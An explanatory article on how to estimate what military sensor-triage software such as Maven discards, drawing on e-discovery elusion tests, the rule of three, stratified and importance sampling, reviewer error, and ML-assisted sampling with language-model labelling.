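# Auditing what sensor-triage algorithms discard

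## What do sensor-triage algorithms discard, and how can anyone check?

Sensor triage is the use of software to select which data from cameras, radars and radio receivers a person will see. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it because they collect far more than their analysts can look at. The software searches a drone's video for vehicles, people or weapons and shows an analyst the likely ones, so the analyst no longer watches the whole flight. Everything else is a discard, whether the recording stays unopened on a server, never leaves the aircraft or is deleted. Nearly all discards show empty road, cloud or rooftops, but a few are misses, meaning they contain a real target.

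Misses are hard to count because no analyst sees them, whereas a false alarm, such as a water tanker flagged as a launcher, goes to an analyst who can recognize the error. Counting misses requires looking through the discarded material, which the agency bought the software to avoid.

### How much goes unwatched

The shortage of people to review drone video came before triage software. *Report Details Government’s Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams*, from the ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, cites a 2010 article that put the video from American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan at 24 years' worth for 2009 alone. That is about 210,000 hours, which some 105 people could watch in full if each spent 2,000 hours a year on it. *The UAV Data Firehose* (2010) describes young Air Force analysts at Langley Air Force Base and other centres who watched every second of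 the footage live and passed warnings to troops. But intelligence staff had gone back to only a small fraction of the stored video.

The familiar claim that the drone video of those wars went unwatched needs qualifying. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) says much of it sat "unused and unwatched", and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that some drones filmed around the clock with no review. The accounts are consistent if the feeds that supported troops on the ground were watched live, video from some other flights was not, and few people ever watched anything a second time.

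Wide-area sensors film a whole district at once and collect more video than people can watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's effort to automate the job, said that about 20 analysts working 24 hours could exploit 6 to 12% of what one such sensor collected, Aviation Today (2017) reported. Two of these systems together produced the equivalent of 12 years of video a day, an Air Force general told a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Keeping up with that would take about 4,400 people watching day and night. The problem is worse with satellites. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maxar has an interest in a large number, and the estimate presumably counts every square kilometre. But even if the true figure were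 a tenth of that, one analyst would need more than eight years to review each day's imagery.

Estimates of the overall share are less reliable. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (Cook, 2021) cites a 2014 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that analysts had access to as little as 5% of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data. That figure is the low end of a range, and it measures how much data analysts could access, not how much they viewed. Allen (2017), who later co-wrote the CSIS explainer, said that most of the sensor data "just disappears".

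### From sensor to screen

After the sensor collects data, a computer divides the stream into items, such as video clips, tiles of a satellite image or radar returns. A trained model then scores each item by how strongly it resembles what the agency is looking for. Items that score above a threshold appear on the display, as an entry in a queue or a box drawn on the video, and items below it become discards.

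*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND study for the Pentagon, uses a spam filter to explain the score. A clumsy phishing email might score 0.99 and a careful forgery 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter catches both, but at 0.6 it lets the forgery through. The same problem arises in war, where the side being watched tries to look ordinary, and a launcher under netting will tend to score lower than one parked in the open.

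The model does not determine where the threshold should be set. A lower threshold shows analysts more, as the US-Canadian air-defence command NORAD found when it loosened its radar filters in February 2023, but it also sends more false alarms to the same number of people. Ish and colleagues calculate that, under most conditions, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analysts can review. This uses analysts' time efficiently, but it also makes the threshold depend on how many analysts are on shift, so a budget change can move it even when the enemy is doing nothing different.

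In their invented example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to view 100. Software that catches 62% of the useful images and correctly rejects 98% of the rest raises the number of useful images found each day from 0.1 to three, but the analyst still misses seven. About four of those scored below the software's threshold. The other three or so were among the roughly 200 images it flagged, of which the analyst opened half. The unopened flagged images are a staffing problem, and a supervisor can count them, but the useful images that scored below the threshold leave no such record.

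Maven is the best-known system of this kind. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Project Maven in April 2017, with a team of six, to apply deep learning to drone video. By that December, analysts were using its first algorithms in the campaign against ISIS. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor. The name now refers to both a Pentagon programme and a software platform. The programme, which several Pentagon offices have run in turn, includes models that detect objects in imagery. The platform, Maven Smart System, shows commanders and analysts those detections in yellow boxes, alongside maps, radar, signals intelligence and documents.

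By 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, a count that CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson. Manson gives a higher number of feeds in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). According to officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. One of them credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). None of these figures shows how much of the input no person ever saw.

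### Where a discard goes

Allen's word "disappears" could describe three quite different events, and which of them happened determines what anyone can still find out.

Some discarded data stays in storage without anyone having viewed it. Each file is labeled with a time and place, and anyone with the right access can open it later. Allen describes how analysts in Iraq rewound stored video after a roadside bomb went off to see who had planted it, when, and where that person had come from. Stored discards are the easiest to check, as long as they are kept.

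Other discarded data is never sent to the ground. A radio link often carries much less than a camera records, so a processor on board the aircraft or satellite can pick out the detections and send only those. The ground station then holds only what the software selected. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson 2026), by a former director for analysis at the US agency for imagery intelligence, lists computing at the edge (on or near the sensor) and in orbit among the advances now ready for military use. Any check on these systems has to be designed in from the start. The processor must send down a small random sample of rejected items, or the aircraft must carry a recorder that a crew can unload after landing. A crew can't unload a satellite, so its sample has to come down over the radio link.

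The system may also delete material after it reaches the ground, overwriting it when storage fills up or the retention period ends. After that, no one can learn what it contained. An agency can still estimate what it tends to lose, but only by examining discards that someone saved before deletion or by testing the same filter on material whose content the testers already know.

### Counting what nobody saw

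Suppose a force collects 1,000,000 video clips a week, and 400 of them contain a real target. A filter shows analysts 20,000 clips and discards the other 980,000. At one minute per clip, reviewing the 20,000 takes about 333 hours, a week's work for eight or nine people. Reviewing all the clips would take more than 400 people.

| | Real target | No target | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shown to an analyst | 360 | 19,640 | 20,000 |
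| Discarded | 40 | 979,960 | 980,000 |
| Total | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |

Three measures can be calculated from this table. Prevalence, the share of all collected items that contain a real target, is 400 in 1,000,000, or 0.04%. Recall, the share of all real targets that the software shows to a person, is 360 of 400, or 90%. The miss rate among discards, which is misses divided by discards, is 40 in 980,000, or one in 24,500. Lawyers who search documents for a court case call this rate elusion, and statisticians call it the false omission rate. Ish and colleagues list its complement, the negative predictive value, which here is 99.996%.

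That last percentage would be nearly as high for a useless filter. With targets this rare, a program that discarded all million clips would have a miss rate of one target per 2,500 discarded clips and a negative predictive value of 99.96%. Its accuracy, the share of clips it sorts correctly, would also be 99.96%, higher than the 98% of the filter in the table. Ish and colleagues warn of the same problem with a missile-warning system. Because a base spends most of its time not under attack, a system can score high on accuracy by rarely or never raising an alarm. Recall is the measure that distinguishes a filter that finds 360 targets from one that finds none.

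Analysts cannot calculate recall from the displayed clips alone. After reviewing all 20,000, they know that 360 are real, which is a precision of 1.8%, or about 55 false clips for every real one. Precision would be the same whether the discards held no misses or 4,000, but recall would be 100% in the first case and about 8% in the second. Of the four standard measures in the RAND study, only precision can be calculated without information about the discards.

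Existing checks fall almost entirely on what the algorithms flag. In Maven Smart System, CSIS explains, human analysts review and validate the labels that the models produce. Even that review may be cursory. Manson describes an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as candidates came up. But a perfectly diligent validator would still only weed out false alarms. Someone watching a live feed with boxes drawn on it can also notice a truck that has no box, but this works only for feeds that somebody has open, and Pierson describes Maven's effect as moving analysts away from exhaustive scanning and into supervision. Seeing the false alarms but not the misses can even make matters worse, because staff who go through 55 false clips for each real one have good reason to ask for a higher threshold, and their screens would not show the extra misses.

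Developers should measure recall before delivery, using test images in which people have marked every target. The result is a reasonable starting point, but it holds only while the test images resemble what the sensor now records. Ish and colleagues give the case of an adversary who fields a new model of tank after the software is in service. Pierson makes a similar point about new variants and camouflage, and notes that classification rules often keep developers from the data they would need to retrain the model. Such failures also come in clusters, because a model that does not recognise the new tank will discard most of its appearances. Losing 40 clips of one unfamiliar vehicle is worse than losing 40 blurred glimpses of familiar ones, but both losses can produce the same miss rate, so someone has to open the discarded clips to tell them apart.

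### Four checks

The most direct check is an audit sample, in which people review discards drawn at random with known probability and use the results to estimate how many real misses there are among all discards. None of the other checks provides this estimate. At a rate of one miss in 24,500 discards, though, the sample must be large before it is likely to contain any.

Retention means keeping the raw data for a set time after triage. It doesn't reveal what triage missed by itself, but the other ways of examining real discards depend on it, if only for the hours it takes to draw a sample. Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018) argue in *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age* that any data may prove relevant long after collection and belongs in archives that analysts can search, subject to the rules that protect information about US persons.

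Re-screening is a second search of retained data with a new question, a different threshold or a newer model. Analysts do this manually when they rewind video after a roadside bomb explodes. They know from the explosion where and when to look, which makes the search easier but limits it to misses that led to something somebody noticed.

A tester can plant a known object in front of the sensor, or a known signal in its data, and see whether it reaches the screen. Because the tester knows what should appear, this works even when the discarded data never leaves the sensor or is gone within the hour. It measures recall only for the kinds of target the tester thought to plant.

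## How many discarded items must be reviewed to learn what was missed?

The simplest audit uses a random sample, as an opinion poll does. A computer draws clips from a complete list of one week's discards, with every clip equally likely to be chosen. People watch the drawn clips and mark any that contain a real target. Dividing the number of marked clips by the number watched estimates the share of discards that contain a target, and multiplying that share by the total number of discards estimates how many targets were missed that week.

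In the worked example, the pile holds 980,000 clips. Suppose reviewers watch 49,000 of them, one in twenty, and find two targets. Each target found represents twenty in the pile, so the estimate is 40 misses. Analysts have already confirmed 360 targets among the clips the filter showed them, so estimated recall is 360 out of 400, or 90%.

The answer is exactly right, but only because the sample was typical. Another sample of 49,000 clips could easily have contained one miss or four, and the auditor would then have reported a recall of 95% or 82%. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding two misses in the sample is compatible with anywhere from about 5 to 144 misses in the pile, or a recall between 71% and 99%. Viewing the sample takes 817 hours, about two and a half times what the analysts spend on the flagged clips.

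Auditors have to choose clips at random, because if a supervisor picks the ones that look interesting, nobody can tell how they relate to the rest. Whole flights are convenient to review, since a reviewer can watch one through, but sixty consecutive clips of the same village are nearly identical and reveal much less than sixty scattered ones. Some clips can have a higher chance of selection than others, which can shrink the sample, provided the auditor knows those chances and weights the results to match.

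### The elusion test

The fullest public record of this kind of audit comes from American lawsuits, where each side must hand over its relevant documents. Because a company may hold millions of emails, its lawyers use keyword searches or trained software to find the relevant ones. In an elusion test, they then read a random sample of the null set, the documents the search rejected. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, a professional association for this kind of work, the test became popular partly because relevant documents are often so rare that a useful random sample of the whole collection would be too burdensome to read.

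Lawyers who want to know how many discarded documents to read can first choose the highest rate of missed documents they will accept, then use a formula to convert that rate into a sample size. If none of the sampled documents is relevant, they can claim with a stated level of confidence that the true rate is no higher than the one they chose. Herbert Roitblat, an information-retrieval scientist, calls this procedure accept-on-zero. He explained it on a blog for lawyers, in e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), and traces the formula to his own article, *Search and Information Retrieval Science* (Roitblat, 2007). He agreed that finding no relevant documents in the sample doesn't prove that the discarded set contains none.

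In the 2018 case *City of Rockford*, a judge ordered an elusion test even though the parties were using only keyword searches, and he found the burden proportionate (e-Discovery Team, *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*).

### What an empty sample proves

The formula behind accept-on-zero gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after an auditor watches n randomly drawn discarded clips and finds no misses. If the miss rate among discards is p, the probability of finding no misses in n clips is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is implausible if its probability is below 5%, so the auditor sets (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

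If reviewers find no misses in a random sample of n discarded items, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a random sample of that size would contain a miss at least 95% of the time.

In the example, reviewers who spend 17 hours watching 1,000 discards and find no targets can use the rule to exclude only miss rates above 0.3%. At that rate, the 980,000 discards would contain 2,940 missed targets. With 360 targets found and up to 2,940 missed, recall could be as low as 11%.

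A sample of that size would probably contain no misses even if the program had discarded some targets. With 40 misses in the pile, 96 audits out of 100 would find none. If the program discarded every clip, including all 400 targets, two audits in three would still find none.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 40 misses, the reviewers must watch about 3 × 24,500 = 73,500 clips, or about 70,700 after allowing for the finite size of the pile. Watching 73,500 clips takes 1,225 hours, which is a week's work for 31 people. Eight or nine people can review everything the filter flags in a week.

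| Discards reviewed, none a miss | Hours | Misses still possible | Recall could be as low as | Chance of an empty sample if there are 40 misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2,940 | 11% | 96% |
| 2,400 | 40 | 1,225 | 23% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 294 | 55% | 66% |
| 24,500 | 408 | 120 | 75% | 37% |
| 73,500 | 1,225 | 40 | 90% | 5% |

In the last column, a sample of 73,500 clips that contains no misses would establish a recall of at least 90%, but a filter whose recall is exactly 90% would produce such a sample only one time in 20. To pass an accept-on-zero test reliably, a filter's recall must be well above the required standard.

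*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes legal teams that draw a sample, find a relevant document, do some more work and then draw a new sample, repeating this until a sample contains no relevant documents. The procedure is biased because it is more likely to stop on a lucky draw. In the example, an audit of 24,500 discards finds no missed items 37% of the time. With five attempts, an office would get at least one such result 90% of the time, even if it never improved the filter.

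Weekly samples can be pooled as long as none are left out. An agency that reviews 1,000 discards a week will have covered 52,000 after a year, which takes 867 hours. If it has found no misses, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 57 misses a week and recall at 86% or better. (A filter with 90% recall would more likely have produced about two misses in the sample.) The pooled figure describes the whole year, and it assumes that the threshold, the software and the opponent's habits stayed roughly the same. If the opponent introduced a new kind of decoy in November, ten months of ordinary traffic would hide its effect.

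### A low miss rate can hide poor recall

With targets this rare, even a filter that discards everything has a low miss rate. The same miss rate can also occur with very different levels of recall. If a busy sector and a quiet sector each have 980,000 discards and 40 misses, both have a miss rate of one in 24,500. But if analysts have found 360 targets in the busy sector and ten in the quiet one, recall is 90% in the first and 20% in the second.

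Lawyers face this problem whenever they set a benchmark. In the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), an Illinois federal court appointed Favro special master to settle disputes over documents. His order gives an elusion rate of 2% as an example of a level below which the parties might agree to stop searching. For the drone filter, 2% of the discards would be 19,600 misses, 49 times the number of targets in the entire collection, so every possible filter would pass.

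The case itself had an elusion rate far below that. Deal Genius's side read 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones were still in it. He thought that searching the whole set at random for so few would, on its face, be disproportionate. But Deal Genius had meanwhile run another keyword search at O2COOL's request, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. He concluded that the elusion rate might be misleading and ordered the company to review the results of a further search.

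He was right not to rely on the 0.08%, but the 28 documents are weaker evidence against the sample than he suggested, because a random draw of 2,397 from 590,706 had only about one chance in nine of including any of them. A sample of that size could only narrow the number of missed documents to between about 70 and 2,000. The elusion rate also does not determine recall here. If 530 documents were missed, recall would be about 9% when measured against the 54 documents that Deal Genius had produced from the searches under test, but close to 80% when measured against the more than 2,000 that it produced late from a wider set of searches.

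### Recall to within five points

An agency may want an estimate of recall, not just a lower limit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) states that estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires a simple random sample of the collection that contains roughly 385 relevant items.

The number comes from the standard formula for the margin of error of a proportion, 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/r), where R is recall and r is the number of real targets in the sample. Empty clips don't count toward r because recall is a proportion of real targets. Setting the margin to 0.05 and R to 0.5, the value that gives the widest margin, yields r = 385.

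Yang and colleagues calculate that if one item in 100 is relevant, a sample needs about 38,500 items to include 385 relevant ones. In the example, only one clip in 2,500 contains a target, so the sample would need about 962,500 of the million clips. The agency would have to watch nearly everything it collected, which would take about 16,000 hours.

This is the worst case, and a careful auditor could review fewer clips. The formula allows for a recall near 50% and assumes a practically endless supply of targets, while the example has 400. The auditor can also sample only the discards, since analysts have already reviewed the 20,000 flagged clips. Estimating a recall of about 90% to within five points would then take roughly 235,000 clips. That is still a quarter of the pile and 3,900 hours of viewing, nearly twelve times as long as analysts spend on the flagged clips.

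### Are the statistics oversold?

Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who helped establish machine-assisted review in American litigation, think their field has badly exaggerated what sampling can do. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), they object to vendors advertising a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence when they mean only that they read about 2,400 documents. That margin is correct for a simple proportion, such as the share of the null set that is relevant, but buyers take it to apply to recall, where the real margin is several times wider. Yang and colleagues also remark on the profession's "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. In the drone example, if a sample of 2,400 discarded items contained no missed items, recall could still be anywhere above 23%.

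But small samples are still useful. Grossman and Cormack write in the same article that a sample of 385 or 2,400 "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success." For example, in an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, lawyers in a real case searched their client's files until they were confident that they had found 75% of the relevant documents. A sample of what they had left behind indicated that they had found only about 20%. Even an estimate that was off by 20 points in either direction would have shown that the lawyers were wrong.

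Sensor triage can fail on that scale too. Suppose an opponent fields a vehicle that the model doesn't recognise, and it appears in 4,000 of the week's discards. Analysts would notice nothing on their screens, but an audit of 1,000 discards, which takes seventeen hours to view, would expose the problem. It would contain about four of the new vehicles, with less than a 2% chance of containing none. The same audit can barely distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 70%, so an agency that reports an empty sample as proof of good performance is making the vendors' mistake.

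Grossman and Cormack go further and doubt that anyone should measure recall on a single job. They compare it to medicine, where trials establish how often an antibiotic works and a doctor prescribes it without measuring a cure rate for each patient. On this view, recall is for choosing between methods under controlled conditions. Roitblat disagrees on his blog, eDiscovery Science (2016). He accepts that nobody knows directly how many relevant documents a collection holds, but argues that recall, however estimated, is still the measure of how complete a search was. He counts elusion among the ways of estimating it.

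In sensor triage, Roitblat has the stronger argument. A drug that works against an infection in trials will usually work in the clinic, but a filter's test results stop applying once an opponent changes vehicles or camouflage. A filter also runs every week, so its small samples can be combined over time, while a lawsuit usually offers one collection and one chance to sample it.

### When the reviewers miss targets too

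These calculations assume that reviewers spot every target in the clips they watch. If they spot only 80%, the audit will on average estimate 32 misses when there are 40. Dividing by the detection rate corrects this (32 / 0.8 = 40). The rule of three changes from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), so if reviewers find no targets in 1,000 clips, the upper limit is 3,675 misses instead of 2,940. At that detection rate, reviewers would need to watch about 92,000 clips to have a 95% chance of spotting at least one of the 40.

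Reviewers distort the estimate more by marking empty clips as targets than by overlooking real targets, because there are so many empty clips. A reviewer who mistakes a shadow for a launcher once in 10,000 clips would add 98 false misses to the scaled-up estimate, and the audit would report about 130 misses instead of 40. The corrected share of clips that contain targets is p = (q − f) / (s − f), where q is the share of audited clips that reviewers mark as targets, s is the share of real targets they spot, and f is the share of empty clips they mark by mistake. Because f is so close to q here, a small error in f changes p a lot. Having a second person check every marked clip is safer than relying on the formula, and it takes little time because there are only a handful.

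It is harder to estimate s, the share of targets that reviewers catch. A supervisor can add clips with confirmed targets to the reviewers' queue without telling them and count how many they catch. But the filter kept those clips, so their targets are probably clearer than the ones in the clips it discarded, and reviewers' detection rate on discards is likely lower than the measured rate.

Reviewers who know that the software has rejected every clip they are viewing will also tend to expect to find nothing. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answer. They argue that when reviewers know or can guess the earlier decision, there is no limit on how wrong the estimate can be. Mixing flagged clips into the queue, with the software's boxes removed, would hide which clips it had rejected, though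 reviewers would have to watch some extra clips.

Analysts who review the flagged clips also make mistakes, which an audit of the discards can't detect. Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery executive who advises lawyers receiving documents, illustrates this with an invented case in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers have read a million documents and marked 250,000 as relevant. An elusion sample, drawn from the unread documents, suggests that 80,000 of those are also relevant, which gives a recall of 76%. Checkers then sample the documents that reviewers have read. They find that a tenth of those marked relevant are not, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant, which lowers recall to 37%.

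Forrest also cites a 2024 study, with Grossman and Cormack among its authors, in which recall estimates from elusion samples alone were 16 to 36 points too high in the five instances he lists. A June 2026 paper from the law firm Redgrave reports a review whose elusion sample implied 100% recall, while an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions put it at 64%. Forrest has an interest in stricter tests and chose these examples, but courts have agreed with him on the method. In litigation against Uber, and in April 2025 in a case over insulin prices, judges rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone and required samples of the reviewed documents too.

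In the drone example, the software shows analysts 360 of the 400 recorded targets, so its recall is 90%. If the analysts overlook a fifth of the targets they are shown, they recognise 288, or 72% of those recorded. To detect this shortfall, the agency needs a sample of the clips its analysts dismissed.

Double review is the usual remedy for human error. If two people who each spot 80% of targets watch the same clips separately, together they will catch 96%, provided that their misses are independent. Often they aren't, because some targets, such as a truck half hidden under trees, are hard for everybody. The overlap between the reviewers' finds can also be used to estimate their detection rate, and a batch of flagged clips with the boxes removed has enough targets to do this. If each reviewer finds 40 targets and 32 are the same, each has caught 32 of the other's 40, which suggests a detection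 rate of 80% and about 50 targets in the batch. Shared blind spots make this estimate of the detection rate too high.

Grossman and Cormack report that a majority vote of three legal experts might reach about 75% recall and precision as judged by an independent expert, compared with about 65% for one expert. Voting suits legal review because lawyers disagree about what counts as relevant. When a target is rare and a second look takes little effort, it makes more sense to have two people review each item and send anything either one marks to a third.

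Double review is a poor way to find more misses, though. Watching clips a second time can catch only the targets the first viewer overlooked, at best 16% of the total, while spending the same time on new clips catches 80% of the targets in them, at least five times as many. An agency with 100 hours a week for review would do better to have two people watch perhaps a tenth of the sample, to measure how often its reviewers are wrong, and spend the remaining time on discards nobody has seen.

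## Can a better-chosen sample be smaller?

Simple random sampling gives a clip of empty sea the same chance of review as a clip that scored just under the threshold. The filter has already scored every discard, and if those scores are informative, most of the misses are among the highest-scoring discards, so an auditor can sample those more often. The estimate stays right on average as long as every discard has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

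Suppose that 30 of the 40 misses in the worked example are among the 20,000 highest-scored discards, and the other ten are among the remaining 960,000. Reviewers who watch 2,000 clips drawn at random from the top 20,000 will find about three misses. If they drew the 2,000 clips from all the discards instead, they would find 0.08 misses on average, and 92 in 100 such samples would contain none. Finding one miss takes about 11 hours of viewing in the top 20,000 and 408 hours across all the discards.

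### What each find stands for

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The auditor divides the discards into groups, or strata, samples each one separately, and multiplies each miss found by the number of discards that a reviewed clip represents. Suppose reviewers watch 2,000 clips from the top band, or one in ten, and 2,000 from the rest, or one in 480. Each miss found in the top band then counts as ten, and each miss found in the rest counts as 480.

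Three finds in the band and none below it give an estimate of 30 misses, which is too low. Most weeks will look like this, because the 2,000 clips sampled from the rest have only a 2% chance of including any of the ten misses there. When they do include one, the estimate jumps to about 510. The estimates average 40 over many weeks, so the method is unbiased, but that doesn't make a single week's figure reliable.

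The best way to divide the reviews depends on what the auditor wants. The table compares four ways to divide 4,000 reviews, which take 67 hours. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value.

| Reviews in the top band | Reviews in the rest | Misses found, on average | Typical error of the estimated 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
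| 82 (simple random sample) | 3,918 | 0.16 | 99 |
| 800 | 3,200 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 71 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 6 | No estimate for the rest |

Putting every review in the top band finds the most misses but leaves 960,000 clips unexamined. Putting only a fifth of the reviews there gives the most precise estimate. That share comes from Neyman allocation, a standard rule that sets the number of reviews in each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. For rare targets, this is roughly the square root of the product of the stratum's size and its number of misses. The remaining clips contain fewer misses than the top band, but there are 48 times as many of them, and they account for most of the uncertainty.

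A better-chosen sample can be smaller, though the number of reviews falls by much less than the number of finds rises. Estimating recall to within five points takes about 235,000 reviews with a simple random sample of the discards and about 89,000 with the best split of reviews between bands, which is still nearly 1,500 hours. If 39 of the 40 misses were in the top band, small samples could shrink by a factor of about 11 instead of 2.6. The auditor doesn't know the true split of misses in advance, and so has to start with a guess and adjust it as finds accumulate.

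Importance sampling takes the same idea further by giving every item its own probability of selection. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, a 2026 paper on finding rare events, explains that drawing from a distribution that favours the event shortens the wait to see one, and that weighting each find corrects for the bias. If an auditor makes m draws, and p is the probability of selecting a particular clip on each draw, a miss in that clip adds 1/(m × p) to the estimated total.

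Samples with a higher share of targets may also help reviewers, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). In a field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026), labellers missed fewer rare items when they received feedback on a balanced mix of cases and gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Even the top band has only one target in 667 clips, so an agency would still need to add known targets to the queue to approach a balanced mix.

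### Targets that score near zero

The top band contains the items the model was unsure about. But a vehicle it has never seen, or a launcher disguised as a farm building, may get a score close to zero, like the roads and rooftops. Reviewers sample those low-scoring items most thinly, so the method is weakest against the failures an opponent would most like to cause.

Suppose a new vehicle appears in 400 of the week's discards, all with scores near zero, so reviews of the top band will never find it. The 2,000 reviews of the rest have a 57% chance of including at least one of these clips. A single find adds 480 to the estimated number of missed clips and lowers estimated recall from 92% to about 41%. The clip may be a fluke, as a supervisor will be tempted to assume, or a reviewer's mistake, which the second check of marked clips should catch. If the vehicle is real, the next step is to review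 more clips from that part of the pile.

The minimum number of low-scored clips to review should depend on the smallest failure the agency insists on noticing. If a vehicle appears in 400 of the low-scored clips, then by the rule of three, a 95% chance of catching it at least once takes 7,200 reviews, or 120 hours. Using the scores to choose which clips to review can't reduce this number, because the error is in the scores themselves.

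### Counting damaged buildings and roosting birds

The closest published test on sensor data is *DISCOUNT* (Perez, Maji and Sheldon, 2024). It estimates the number of objects in image collections that are too large for people to search, using a detector too unreliable to do the counting alone. Its method, k-DISCOUNT, runs the detector on every image, then draws images with probability proportional to the detector's count. People count the objects in the drawn images, and the method multiplies the detector's total by the average ratio of the human count to the detector's count. If the detector counts 1,000 damaged buildings and the ratio averages 0.7, the estimate is 700. Because the draw covers the whole collection, one sample yields estimates for many districts or dates.

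Perez and colleagues tested k-DISCOUNT on satellite images of Palu, the Indonesian city hit by a tsunami in 2018, using the detector that won a damage-assessment contest run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. They also tested it on bird roosts, whose morning departures show up on American weather radar. The detectors alone had errors of 136% on the buildings and 149% on the birds. k-DISCOUNT needed about a third as many samples as simple random sampling to bring the error down to 20%.

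Their headline saving is larger, at 9 to 12 times less labelling effort. Most of the difference comes from a separate assumption, that people check boxes the detector has already drawn, at about 9 seconds each, instead of drawing and checking their own, at 34.5 seconds. An audit of discards can't count on this saving, because its reviewers only have to say whether a clip contains a target and never needed to draw boxes. Reviewers who looked only at the detector's boxes also could not find what the detector had missed. The bird test has this problem, because its "true" counts come from detector tracks that people had screened and corrected. The building test is better evidence, since its true counts come from separate labels.

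The threefold saving in samples is the part that might carry over, and it is close to the 2.6 in the worked example. But damaged buildings were common in Palu, whereas only one discarded clip in 24,500 contains a target. The method also needs a detector whose counts track the true counts reasonably well. Its estimates are unbiased only if every image that contains an object could be selected, so Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to any count of zero. If someone then finds an object in one of those images, it gets an enormous weight.

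Their confidence intervals were also too narrow. On the bird counts, the 95% intervals contained the true value at most about 80% of the time. A few very large weights account for much of the uncertainty, so a sample that happens to include none of them makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The problem is likely to be worse for an agency that uses the method on rarer targets.

Newer methods update the predictions during the audit. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes one by Hamilton and colleagues, called Active Measurement, which changes the sampling probabilities as people label more items and has been used to estimate bird counts. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also uses the model's predictions to reduce the noise in the final estimate. In a sensor audit, confirming the first clip of a new vehicle could raise the chance of selection for every similar clip, but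 someone still has to find that first clip.

### A language model as reviewer

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has a similar problem with posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to such posts. A post's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from the company's safety models, plus a small constant so that no post's chance is zero. Posts without a score get a typical one, so new material stays in the sample. A language model that can read images then labels the sampled posts according to a written policy, and people check some of the labels.

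In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest doesn't disclose the absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were. In a simulation with violations in 0.5% of posts, the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, about as much as labeling 3.4 times as many posts would. But when Dobi and colleagues relied more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times wider than with the plain score, because a few violating posts with low scores received very large weights.

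Pinterest's sampling method is useful for sensors that never send their discards to the ground, because it can draw a weighted sample as posts stream past, without storing them all. For each item with weight w, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w, then keeps the items with the smallest results. Heavily weighted items tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. An aircraft's processor could do this during a flight while storing only the sample. It would also have to record the cutoff for keeping items and the weight of each item kept, so that the auditor could later calculate the chances of selection.

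The language model cut the cost per label by about 95% and raised the number of labels about a hundredfold. Dobi and colleagues report accuracy within about 3% of human reviewers on test posts that experts had checked. But they warn that when violations are rare, false positives do more damage than missed violations. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the labeller wrongly marks one acceptable post in 1,000, about half of the posts it marks are acceptable.

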